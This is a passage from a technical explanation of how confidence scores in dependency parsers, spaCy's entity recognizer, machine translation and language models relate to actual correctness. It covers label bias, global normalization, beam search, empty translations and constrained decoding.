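Once the recognizer has begun a person at *Grace*, the headline will contain one false entity regardless of the actions that follow. Ending the name at *Period* adds no further error, and neither does extending it to *Ends*, but extending it past *Ends* would, because the false name would then include *Friday*. So the action that completes "Grace Period" is correct by the training rule, and its score of 0.97 is justified. A user who took 0.97 as the chance that Grace Period is a person would be badly misled. The only sign of doubt is the score of 0.51 at the first word.

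Multiplying the two probabilities for the entity gives a more sensible-looking 0.49, but that number also depends on how the model divides its probability between closing and continuing. Training includes configurations like this one after both real and false names have begun, and after a false name the oracle often accepts either action. If the split were 0.60 to 0.40, the product would drop to 0.31, although nothing about the word *Grace* had changed.

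Language models have a similar problem when they reason before answering. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems. They note that the tokens of a final answer can be very likely given reasoning that is wrong. For every combination of model and problem set, confidence based on the answer tokens alone had a higher calibration error than confidence based on the whole text, though in some cases the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

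### A parser with calibrated actions

None of this prevents a parser from learning real probabilities for its actions. Goldberg's 2013 parser did so while keeping the dynamic oracle. An ordinary probabilistic classifier expects one correct label per example, but a dynamic oracle may accept several actions. Goldberg therefore added up the probability of the whole accepted set $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid x; w) = \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} \exp(w \cdot \phi(x, y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(x, y'))}.$$

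The sum in the denominator runs over all actions, and the loss for one configuration is $-\log P(Y \mid x; w)$. In step 7, the probabilities were 0.596 for SHIFT, 0.400 for RIGHTARC and 0.004 for LEFTARC. The loss is 0.52 if only SHIFT is correct, but 0.004 if SHIFT and RIGHTARC are both correct, so in the second case training can barely reduce it further.

Unlike perceptron training, training with this loss makes the size of the scores meaningful. Suppose that in a large group of configurations the model cannot distinguish, SHIFT is the only correct action 60% of the time and RIGHTARC the other 40%. The average loss is lowest when the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A higher number for SHIFT would lower the loss where SHIFT is correct, but would raise it enough in the other cases to increase the average.

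Goldberg also had to change how the parser encountered its own mistakes during training. The perceptron version usually followed the highest-scoring action, but the new learning algorithm fitted the training data so quickly that this action was nearly always right, which left few mistakes to learn from. Goldberg instead chose the next action at random according to the model's probabilities, so an action with a probability of 0.2 was followed about one time in five. On English, this gave 92.30% correct heads, compared with 91.77% when the parser usually followed the highest-scoring action.

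The probabilistic parser's accuracy was within 0.7 points of the perceptron parser's in all six languages. It was slightly higher in German, English, Spanish and Korean, and slightly lower in French and Swedish. Goldberg then grouped the probabilistic parser's top-scoring actions by probability and counted how many in each group were correct. The table shows the results for three of the languages, leaving out the few actions with probabilities below 0.3.

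| Probability of chosen action | English actions | Correct, English | Correct, German | Correct, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 139 | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 323 | 62% | 54% | 63% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 1,200 | 64% | 66% | 55% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 1,400 | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 1,700 | 74% | 73% | 65% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2,900 | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 69,000 | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 1,700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

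Goldberg called the output "calibrated and trustworthy", which is a fair description for English when the probabilities are 0.5 or higher. Below 0.5, the probabilities are too low. The loss may be part of the reason, because when two actions are both acceptable, each can have a probability of 0.45 and the chosen one will still be correct. The probabilities are less accurate for Korean, where actions with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct only 72% of the time, and those between 0.7 and 0.8 only 65%. The test conditions also made parsing easier, since the parser received the annotators' word classes instead of a tagger's predictions.

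In the same table, 2% of the 69,000 English actions with a probability above 0.9 were wrong. That is almost 1,400 mistakes, which is a lot, according to a footnote. They make up about 40% of all the parser's wrong actions, based on the table's rounded counts. Arc-eager takes two actions per word, so a confident mistake turned up about once every 28 words, or nearly once per newspaper-length sentence.

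### Why calibrated actions do not make a calibrated tree

If the gold tree is one that the system can build, the parser produces it exactly when every action has a cost of zero. The chance of a fully correct tree is therefore

$$P(\text{tree correct}) = \prod_{j} P(a_j \text{ costs } 0 \mid a_1, \dots, a_{j-1} \text{ all cost } 0,\; x).$$

Each factor is the chance that an action is correct for this sentence, given that all earlier actions were correct. A calibration table for actions instead averages over many sentences, and over configurations both before and after a mistake.

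Wrong actions can cluster just as wrong arcs can, so the product of the action probabilities may be misleading even if each probability is perfectly calibrated. If each of the 40 actions for a 20-word sentence has a probability of 0.98, the product is 0.45. At that rate, 100 such sentences would contain about 80 mistakes. Only 20% of the trees would be right if each mistake fell in a different sentence, but 80% would be right if the mistakes came in groups of four. Real mistakes probably come in groups, since one mistake makes another more likely.

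Small calibration errors also accumulate over actions, as they do over arcs. In Goldberg's table, 98% of the English actions with probabilities between 0.9 and 1.0 were correct, but the table does not give their average probability. If that average was 0.995 instead of 0.98, the product over 40 actions would be 0.82 instead of 0.45.

The product of the step probabilities also doesn't drop much when the parser makes a confident mistake. An action with a probability of 0.97 lowers the product by 3%, whether the action is right or wrong. The actions that follow may all have probabilities near 1, because they are correct under the oracle given a tree that already contains the mistake. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one at every step also causes label bias, which means that later words cannot lower the score of a path that has few alternatives.

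### Entity confidence in spaCy

spaCy's users ran into most of these difficulties in practice. In *Accessing probabilities in NER*, a thread on the Prodigy forum, a user who wanted to compare spaCy's entities with those of another classifier asked for their probabilities. Honnibal explained that the greedy objective accepts any action that introduces no new errors from the current state, and compared this to the idea of "sunk cost". Once an entity has begun, the model may be very confident about continuing it, so the action scores don't give good probabilities for entities.

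Honnibal's alternative was a global objective, which trains the model on complete analyses. A beam search collects the most likely correct analyses and the most likely incorrect ones, training treats everything outside those two sets as having no weight, and the update works back through all the steps that led to them. After such training, the beam can also supply a confidence for an entity $e$. If $B$ is the set of analyses left in the beam and $s(z)$ is the score of analysis $z$, converted to a positive number,

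$$\text{conf}(e) = \frac{\sum_{z \in B,\; e \in z} s(z)}{\sum_{z \in B} s(z)}.$$

Suppose the beam for the headline holds three analyses with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first and third label Grace Period as a person, the entity's confidence is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. This score applies to the complete entity, so it reflects the uncertainty about how the entity began, even if the closing action was easy to predict.

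The weak point is the set $B$, because if every analysis in the beam contains the entity, the two sums are equal and the confidence is exactly 1.0, however poor the analyses are. A wider beam helps only if it keeps real alternatives, and pruning can remove them. In spaCy's *ner.pyx*, the source file for the recognizer, the beam version keeps up to 32 analyses by default but drops any that score less than 1% of the best one. If only one analysis remains, every entity in it gets a confidence of 1.0.

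In the same reply, Honnibal also warned that beam search can run on weights from greedy training, but the probabilities then "likely won't be well calibrated". Most of the pretrained models had been trained with the greedy objective, so this was the usual situation. Prodigy also started from those models, but it then corrected them with beam updates as the user annotated.

Mede asked for the same number in a Stack Overflow question, *how to get spacy ner probability*, and one answer included output from a test text that mentioned Japan, the European Union, the United States and America. spaCy's standard greedy search found all four. Beam search gave Japan and America scores above 0.999, but the European Union and the United States did not reach the cutoff of 0.2. Another user reported the reverse, an entity that scored 0.99 but was missing from spaCy's normal output. The scores came from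 beam search, which did not always agree with the greedy search that produced the output people were using.

Lightrun's *Confidence Score for NER*, a copy of a spaCy GitHub issue, describes a user whose confidence scores ranged from about 0.67 to 0.999. After an update of the English model to version 2.3.0, many of the scores were 1.0 or 0.0. A beam with too little variety would produce scores of 1.0, but the copied discussion does not establish why the scores changed. By March 2021, another user had collected six separate threads on entity confidence and complained that it was hard to tell which method spaCy recommended.

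spaCy 3 removed the function that the old recipe called. In *spacy 3 confidence score on named entity recognition*, Sadri asked for a replacement, and one reply described trying the new beam component. It gave plausible scores for a toy model, though even there the word *and* got 0.47 as a location while *London* got 0.53. On a real model trained on about 5,000 documents, greedy search found the expected entities, but the beam listed hundreds of tokens, including punctuation, with scores such as 0.013. This is one user's experience, and that user suspected a mistake in the setup.

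The developers responded by no longer deriving entity confidence from actions. Explosion's *Spancat* describes a component, added in version 3.1, that first proposes candidate stretches of text and then classifies each one as a whole. This classification does not depend on earlier actions, so the sunk-cost problem does not arise. According to spaCy's *SpanCategorizer* documentation, the standard version gives each label its own probability and keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.5. The probabilities need not sum to one, and overlapping entities can both score highly, as with "Bank of China" as an organization and "China" as a place.

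These scores refer to the event users care about, but they still need to be checked against how often the spans are right. Explosion calls them "more meaningful confidences" but does not make that comparison. In its test on biomedical text, the component considered 486,903 candidates to find 5,474 entities, and about a quarter of the spans it returned were wrong.

The older recognizer is still available, but spaCy's documentation for *EntityRecognizer* lists entities and their labels among its outputs, without scores. A reply in *Spacy's NER score*, on spaCy's discussion forum, explains that the greedy model doesn't calculate scores for final entities and recommends the span categorizer. In *Using spancat for ner confidence scores*, on the Prodigy forum, efratmentel got the same advice, with the warning that this requires training a new model. For parsers, spaCy's source code includes a version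 with the global objective, which learns probabilities for whole parses. Keith and colleagues instead sample whole trees from a parser's distribution.

### Where step scores help

Step scores are more useful inside the parser, which can use them to identify choices to reconsider. Ordinary beam search puts the same effort into every sentence, even when no choice is close. Choi and McCallum (2013), in *Transition-based Dependency Parsing with Selectional Branching*, made the extra work depend on the scores. Their parser first builds one tree greedily, recording the second-best action wherever the best action leads it by no more than 0.88 in probability. It then returns to each recorded step, takes the alternative action, and continues greedily to the end. The parser selects the tree with the highest average step score.

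In the anchovies sentence, only step 7 would qualify, because SHIFT leads RIGHTARC by just 0.196, while the lead at every other step with a choice is above 0.95. The parser would take twelve actions for the first tree and six more for the alternative that starts at step 7. A beam of two would take almost 24. The difference grows with the size of the beam. For a sentence that takes 40 actions and has three doubtful steps, the parser would take at most 154 actions by Choi and McCallum's formula, whereas a full beam of 80 could take 3,200.

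On *Wall Street Journal* text, this method found the right head for 92.96% of words and took 9 milliseconds per sentence. The same model with greedy search alone got 92.26% in 2 milliseconds. According to Choi and McCallum, the best earlier transition-based parser with a comparable beam search got 92.9% in 30 milliseconds. In their development data, the extra search kept the first greedy tree for 1,095 of 1,700 sentences (64%) and changed the answer for the rest.

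Choi and McCallum chose the threshold of 0.88 by trying values from 0.83 to 0.92 and keeping the one that gave the most accurate trees, so it does not mean that actions scoring above it are 88% likely to be correct. With a smaller beam, 0.85 worked best. To decide when a second parse is needed, the scores only have to be generally lower where the parser tends to make mistakes. A needless second parse takes a few milliseconds, but a mistake to which the parser gives a probability of 0.97 never triggers one.

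Step scores can also flag doubtful arcs for a human reader. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *Employing Oracle Confusion for Parse Quality Estimation*, gave each arc a confusion score based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a) \log_2 p(a).$$

The entropy is 1.0 bits at step 7, where two actions are close in probability, and 0.06 bits at step 9, where RIGHTARC has a probability of 0.993. Jain and colleagues tested their score on 18 languages and found that most arcs with high confusion were errors. This is evidence that the score helps distinguish wrong arcs from correct ones, so an annotator could sensibly check the most confused arcs first, but the score doesn't give the probability that a particular arc is wrong.

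The uncertainty about an arc can also arise at an earlier step than the one that draws it. The parser draws the arc from *pizza* to *with* at step 10, where its choice has a probability of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.06 bits. But it decided on this attachment three steps earlier, when it chose SHIFT and kept *pizza* on the stack. A program that checked only the entropy of the action that draws each arc would mark the one ambiguous attachment in the sentence as safe.

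## Whether the most probable whole output is the likeliest to be right

Beam search usually finds outputs with a higher whole-output probability than greedy search does. The extra computation is worthwhile only if more probable outputs are also more often right.

Suppose a system builds its output in two steps. The first step produces A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has five equally likely continuations, and B has one.

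| Output | First step | Second step | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | 0.6 | 0.2 each | 0.12 each |
| B1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

Greedy search picks A and returns an output with probability 0.12, while beam search with a width of two returns B1, with probability 0.40. The most probable output starts with the less probable first choice. If the probabilities match how often each output is right, then B1 is the output most likely to be fully correct, at 40% compared with 12% for each of the others. But a user who only needs the first step to be right does better with A, which is right 60% of the time.

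The most probable output is the best choice for someone who needs every part to be correct, provided the probabilities are accurate. Several things can make them inaccurate.

### Label bias

The system in the example is locally normalized, which means that softmax makes the probabilities sum to one at every step. Only one action is legal after B, and a single legal action always gets probability 1, whatever the evidence. Suppose the system reads another word of the input between the two steps, and this word makes B1 absurd. The classifier may give the action after B a linear score of −50, but B1 keeps its probability of 0.40 and is still the most probable output.

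A second legal action helps only a little. Suppose a parser that sees one word ahead has kept *pizza* on the stack in "They ate the pizza with forks". By step 10 it has to draw an arc between *pizza* and *with*, in one direction or the other. If the two options score −20 and −22, both scores are very low, but softmax still gives the better option a probability of 0.88. The path therefore loses only 12% of its probability at this step, even though it ends in a tree that scores very badly.

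*A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) describes the same bias in systems that turn sentences into programs or queries. The number of legal actions varies from step to step, and actions with few competitors tend to get higher probabilities. The model therefore favours early choices that leave it few options later.

### Normalizing once, over whole outputs

Like the graph-based models that assign probabilities to whole trees, a globally normalized model adds up the linear scores and applies softmax once, to complete outputs:

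$$p_G(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x) = \frac{\exp \sum_{j} \rho(s_j, a_j)}{\sum_{a'_1, \dots, a'_n} \exp \sum_{j} \rho(s'_j, a'_j)}.$$

The denominator sums over every legal sequence of actions. In the two-step example, let the exponentiated scores be 6 for A, 4 for B, 1 for each of A's continuations and $w$ for B's only continuation. The probability of B1 is then $4w/(30 + 4w)$, which is 0.57 if $w$ is 10, 0.12 if $w$ is 1, and about 0.001 if $w$ is 0.01. With local normalization it would be 0.40 in all three cases.

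Andor and colleagues prove that global models can represent more distributions than local ones when each score depends only on the input read so far. Their example has two possible inputs. The correct tags for "a b c" are A B C, and those for "a b e" are A D E. When a local tagger reaches *b*, it must split a probability of 1 between B and D without knowing whether *c* or *e* comes next. Multiplying by later probabilities can't raise either share, so its probabilities for the two correct answers add up to at most 1, for example 0.5 each. A global model can bring both close to 1, because the last word lowers the total score of the wrong path. Letting the local tagger see one word ahead solves this example, but any fixed amount of lookahead fails if the run of *b*s is long enough.

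Andor and colleagues measured the effect in parsing by hiding all later words from the scoring function. A greedy local parser then found the right head for 76.96% of words, a local parser with a beam for 81.35%, and a global parser for 93.60%. When the parsers could see later words, the gap between the last two shrank to less than a point (93.07% and 94.01%).

They also trained models to shorten news sentences by keeping or dropping each word. For a sentence about a court appearance by Pervez Musharraf, the local model assigned a probability of 0.13 to the version that greedy search found and 0.16 to a version with no words, which beam search returned. The global model assigned the empty version a probability of less than 0.0001.

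The drawback is that the denominator usually has too many terms to compute. In training, Andor and colleagues replaced it with a sum over the analyses in the beam. A probability calculated this way depends on which analyses the beam contains, as do the entity confidences in spaCy.

### Models that read the whole input first

This kind of label bias arises only when a model must choose part of its output before it has seen all of the input. A translation model normally reads the whole source sentence before it writes the first word, and a local model that sees the entire input at every step can represent any distribution over outputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) therefore reject label bias as an explanation for the faults of standard translation models.

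Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, tested this by controlling how much of the sentence a tagger could see. The tagger assigned each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. When it read only from left to right, its accuracy was 83.35% with local normalization and 85.50% with global normalization. When it read in both directions, global normalization gave no advantage, scoring 92.63% against 92.78% for local. The left-to-right gain also depended on how training began, since the two models tied with ordinary starting weights.

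Their translation results depended even more on the starting weights. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, the global model scored 29.27 and the local one 27.71 when the starting weights were designed for global normalization. With ordinary starting weights, the global model scored 26.24 and the local one 29.28. Goyal and colleagues attribute the global model's advantage in the first case to beam search. In a local model, the continuations of a bad partial translation must still have probabilities that sum to one, so they can push better candidates out of the beam. But the best local system did as well as the best global one, which suggests that reading the whole input removes most of the problem.

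### The empty translation

Even a model that reads the whole input can give its highest probability to a useless output. A bad translation can result from a search error or a model error. In a search error, the program fails to find the output that the model scores highest. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a model error as the model giving a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Beam search makes the two errors hard to tell apart because it can miss the top-scoring output.

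Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, eliminated search errors by using an exact search. Each added token lowers a translation's log-probability, so once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one found so far, the program can skip all its continuations. This made exact search feasible for translating 2,169 English sentences into German, though it was far too slow for everyday use.

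| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was the empty string for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and more accurate model, this still happened for 25.8% of sentences. The translation systems of the time worked as well as they did partly because their search failed to find the most probable translation.

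An empty translation can be the most probable output partly because its probability has only one factor, that of the end token at the first step, while the probability of a 20-word translation has about twenty. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, work through this for a German-to-English model. Human translations had an average log-probability of −0.51 per token, which makes about −10.2 for 20 tokens, or 1 in 27,000. The empty translation was more probable, with a log-probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000.

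Still, the German-English training data contained no empty translations, so a well-trained model should have learned that translations are never empty. Shi and colleagues found two reasons why it had not. One was label smoothing, a common training method that sets the target for the correct token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. Without smoothing, the average log-probability per token rose to −0.40. At that average, a 20-token translation scored −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. But many sentences scored below this average, and a beam of 512 still returned an empty translation for 43% of sentences, compared with 52.5% with smoothing.

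The end token had a larger effect. Every translation in the training data ends with the same token, whatever its length, so the model gives that token some probability even at the start of a translation. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each length, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

Label smoothing also shows that testing calibration on single tokens reveals little about whole outputs. Earlier studies had found that label smoothing improves calibration, but *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that it usually increases how often the empty string is more probable than the beam search output. Both can be true because expected calibration error depends only on the most likely token at each step. It therefore doesn't detect a small excess of probability on the end token, which is enough to make an empty translation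 the most probable output.

### Dividing by length

A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the German example, this gives the human translation a score of −0.51, well above the empty one's −9.41. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this division with exact search on about half of their sentences. It raised the BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought the translations to roughly the right length, but ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no division scored 37.0. When they instead forced exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. So among translations of the right length, the most probable one was quite good.

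Dividing an output's score by its length doesn't help when a bad output has a normal length. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point out in *MAP's not dead yet* that if a model sometimes copies the source sentence instead of translating it, the copy is about as long as a real translation.

Dividing by length also favors padded outputs. Suppose an output has ten tokens with a probability of 0.80 each, and the model adds ten routine tokens at 0.99 each. The probability of the whole output falls from 0.107 to 0.097, but the length-adjusted score, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rises from 0.80 to 0.89. That mean is not the probability of any event, so there is no reason to expect 89% of such outputs to be right. Length correction has similar limits when researchers use language models to score grammaticality.

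### Is the model at fault, or the choice of a single output?

Eikema and Aziz blame the practice of taking the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence, choosing each token according to the model's probabilities. In each test set, at most a third of the sentences yielded any empty translations, and those that did yielded only about one in 1,000. The random translations were also closer in length to human ones than beam search outputs were.

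On news text, 1,000 random translations between English and German together covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. Eikema and Aziz argue that when so many translations are possible, the most probable one is essentially arbitrary. They recommend choosing the candidate that best agrees with the others, because random translations were worse on average than those from beam search. Parsers have fewer alternatives, and Keith and colleagues found that the tree their sampler drew most often was only slightly less accurate than the tree from greedy decoding.

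This spread is also a reason not to read a whole output's probability as its chance of being right. A good translation may have a probability of one in a million because the total is divided among a huge number of good translations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this among the obstacles to getting confidence scores from language models. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but each has its own probability, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible wordings. Hu and colleagues add that later training and the settings used to generate text often skew the token probabilities.

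Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can have a terrible most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. One bad example in a trillion is then enough to make a bad output the most probable, even though random sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

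Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If a model learns from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a story sampled at random from the model will contain about ten errors, while the most probable story will contain none.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on language models. The most probable response of LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions that were trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA-7B's top response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact. This fits the theory, because a question with one short answer does not spread the probability over many good responses.

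An empty top output therefore does not prove that a model is faulty. But the German-English model was faulty, because its training data contained no empty translations and changing the end token almost eliminated empty outputs.

### Probability and quality in large language models

Larger models have not ended the problem in translation. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search with a small beam as still among the most widely used methods, and notes that quality falls beyond a certain beam size. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) addresses the cause by training a model's probabilities to correlate with the quality of its translations, a step that ordinary training does not include. Afterwards, the probabilities were a better guide to quality than some systems built specifically to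 estimate it.

For reasoning problems, some researchers have argued that more probable outputs are better. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of every whole output to a power, rescaled the results to sum to one, and drew answers from approximately that distribution. In the two-step example, squaring the whole-output probabilities gives B1 a probability of 0.69, because $0.4^2$ is 0.16 and the five outputs that start with A have only 0.072 between them. The usual "temperature" setting changes the probabilities at each step instead, and squaring them that way would give A a probability of 0.69. On mathematics, coding and science questions, Karan and Du's method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, further training with reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, states the underlying assumption that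 the more probable responses to a given prompt tend to be right more often.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct, using eight ways of generating text, six benchmarks and three families of open models. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often, and the relationship was very strong on a set of competition mathematics problems. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one. Settings that produced more probable answers also did not reliably produce more accurate ones.

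Whole-output probability can therefore give users some help in deciding which answers to check, since it tends to be lower on questions that the model gets wrong. It is much less useful for choosing between several answers to one question. Zenn and Geiping also found that the relationship between probability and correctness was weaker where the model was less accurate. On a test of following instructions, it was often negative for models without further training. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that very low probabilities were a strong sign of wrong answers, and recommends using probability to filter out poor outputs instead of maximizing it.

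*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examines where gains like Karan and Du's come from. The sampling methods did not reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computing. A simpler procedure, which generates several answers at once and regularly keeps the most probable partial ones, reproduced most of the gains. Training a model to match the intended distribution more closely improved accuracy only for some models and tasks. Favouring probable answers can evidently help, but mainly when the model is already fairly good at the task.

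Searching harder for a high-probability output can also lower accuracy. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), a beam search of width four that ranked candidates by the model's own per-token probability lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model, and made no difference for a Qwen model. A wider search has more chances to pick a candidate whose score is too high by accident. When a separate model scored the candidates, the same search raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

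### Probabilities under a required format

Systems that have to produce a valid database query, or any other fixed format, usually mask illegal tokens by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. If $\alpha_t$ is the total probability of the legal tokens at step $t$ before masking, the masked system generates output $y$ with probability

$$q(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\alpha_t} = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}.$$

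The model's real probability for $y$, given that the output is valid, is $p(y)$ divided by the total probability of all valid outputs. That total is the same for every output, so dividing by it preserves their order. The product of the $\alpha_t$ varies between outputs, so masking can reverse the order of two valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how this variation changes the ratio of their probabilities.

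*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses an example with 17 valid strings that the model considers equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Suppose each string has five binary digits, and the valid ones are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Both first digits are legal, and each has a probability of 0.5. After a 0, the mask allows only more 0s, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/32. This is label bias again, except that here the format removes the alternatives. Reading the whole input in advance doesn't prevent it, because the model's probabilities are computed without accounting for the mask.

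*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that, to get the right distribution, a system would have to weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to complete a valid output. *GrammarRL* (2026) says that calculating this chance exactly is generally impractical. Generating outputs without constraints and discarding the invalid ones also gives the right distribution, but it is slow if valid outputs are rare.

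For a user who wants a confidence score, the larger danger is that masking can hide the low probability the model originally gave an output. Suppose someone asks a pizza database a question that it can't answer. The model gives 0.98 to tokens that would start an English explanation and 0.02 to `SELECT`. If the format allows only queries, masking raises the probability of `SELECT` to 1. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about any step with a single legal token. If the rest of the query has a probability of 0.9, the system reports 0.9 for an output to which the model originally gave 0.018.

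Developers can record the probabilities from before masking, but these are ambiguous too. The model might have given `SELECT` a probability of only 0.02 because it would otherwise have written "Here is your query:" first, followed by the same query.

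## Whether a parser's or language model's score shows that a sentence is grammatical

Developers have also used scores to judge whether a system's input is grammatical, expecting ungrammatical sentences to score lower than grammatical ones. Such a score could help to mark essays or filter machine translations. Whether it is useful for these tasks depends first on which probability it represents.

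### A probability for the tree or for the sentence

The probabilistic parsers described so far give the probability of a tree $t$ for a sentence $x$ that someone has already supplied. Over all possible trees, these probabilities sum to one:

$$\sum_t P(t \mid x) = 1.$$

The parser divides the same total score among the possible trees for any string of words, whether the string is good English or a jumble like "anchovies the with ate pizza They".

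An arc-standard parser gives the tree for a one-word input a probability of exactly 1, even if the "word" is *xqzt*, because the only legal sequence of actions is SHIFT followed by RIGHTARC. By contrast, the parse of "They ate the pizza with anchovies" had a probability of only 0.53, mostly because the sentence has two plausible readings. Ambiguity lowers this kind of score, and many grammatical sentences are ambiguous.

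A generative grammar gives the joint probability of a tree and its sentence, $P(t, x)$, while a language model gives the probability of the sentence itself, $P(x)$. The three quantities are connected by

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{P(t, x)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(x) = \sum_t P(t, x).$$

Suppose a sentence has two trees, with joint probabilities of $6 \times 10^{-20}$ and $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and a scrambled version of it has two trees with $6 \times 10^{-30}$ and $4 \times 10^{-30}$. The scrambled version is ten billion times less probable. But the trees' conditional probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, because dividing by $P(x)$ removes this difference.

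A conditional parser may still give ungrammatical sentences lower scores because they differ from those in its treebank, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Parsers that overlook mistakes

Developers usually want a parser to ignore mistakes and recover the intended structure. Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, measured how well eight dependency parsers, four of them transition-based, do this. They ran each parser on the original and corrected versions of 10,000 sentences by learners of English, each with at least one error. They compared the two trees, ignoring arcs connected to words that appear in only one version. In "I appreciate all about this", for example, the extra word *about* lowers a parser's score only if it disrupts the rest of the tree.

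Seven of the parsers could be trained on newspaper text. Their trees for the learners' sentences matched those for the corrected sentences with a score of 93% to 94%, where 100% would mean that the errors made no difference. They scored 73% to 78% on 10,000 machine-translated sentences, which often contained many errors. Wrong words lowered the scores less than missing or extra words did.

A parse tree that barely changes when the sentence contains a mistake is no use for finding the mistake. But Hashemi and Hwa compared trees, not scores, so their results don't show whether a tree's probability drops when a mistake barely changes its shape.

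### Parse probabilities as a grammar check

Wong and Dras (2010), in *Parser Features for Sentence Grammaticality Classification*, tested this with the Stanford Parser, which scores a tree by combining the probabilities of the grammar rules in it. In one of their examples, the sentence "There is no asbestos in our products now" has a negative log-probability of 54.4. Adding a stray *at* before *in* raises this to 62.6, so the faulty version is less probable. But another of their examples, "The turmoil in junk bonds may last for years, investors and traders say", is grammatical and scores 84.0, so any cutoff that rejects the faulty asbestos sentence also rejects this one.

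Wong and Dras therefore trained one version of the parser on *Wall Street Journal* sentences and another on copies in which a program had inserted errors, such as missing words, extra words and wrong verb forms. They gave a classifier the probability of each version's best tree. Since both versions score the same words, comparing their probabilities should cancel much of the effect of length and vocabulary. On 3,840 test sentences, half of them faulty, the classifier was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74.2% when the faulty sentences had been through a second round of errors.

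Wong and Dras also expected the rules in the trees to reveal errors that the overall probability does not. Some rules did separate faulty sentences from the originals, such as one for a noun phrase with two determiners in a row, followed by an adjective and a noun, which occurred 225 times in the faulty training sentences and only twice in the originals. But there were almost 40,000 faulty training sentences, so even a rule like this one catches few of them. Adding the 100 most useful rules from the parser's own trees raised accuracy to only 66.0% on the first test and 75.6% on the second. Part of the problem was the parser's tolerance of errors, which developers want. When *if* replaced *is*, for example, the parser built the same tree as before.

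Wong and Dras's results were in line with earlier work. They report that *Judging Grammaticality* (Wagner, Foster and van Genabith, 2009) reached 65% to 75% by combining a probabilistic parser, a hand-written grammar and short sequences of word classes. The most useful features came from the probabilistic parser and included differences between the log-probabilities of parse trees.

Automatically inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *Predicting Grammaticality on an Ordinal Scale*, Heilman, Cahill and colleagues (2014) collected 3,129 sentences from essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test. An expert and five crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 (incomprehensible) to 4 (perfect). Heilman and colleagues then built a system to predict the average rating from spelling mistakes, the frequency of word sequences in newspapers, language model scores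 and the output of several parsers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.644 with the ratings, while two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.759 with each other. In a yes-or-no version of the task, its best accuracy was 80.7%, which is higher than the earlier results, but giving every sentence the more common label would score 74.8%.

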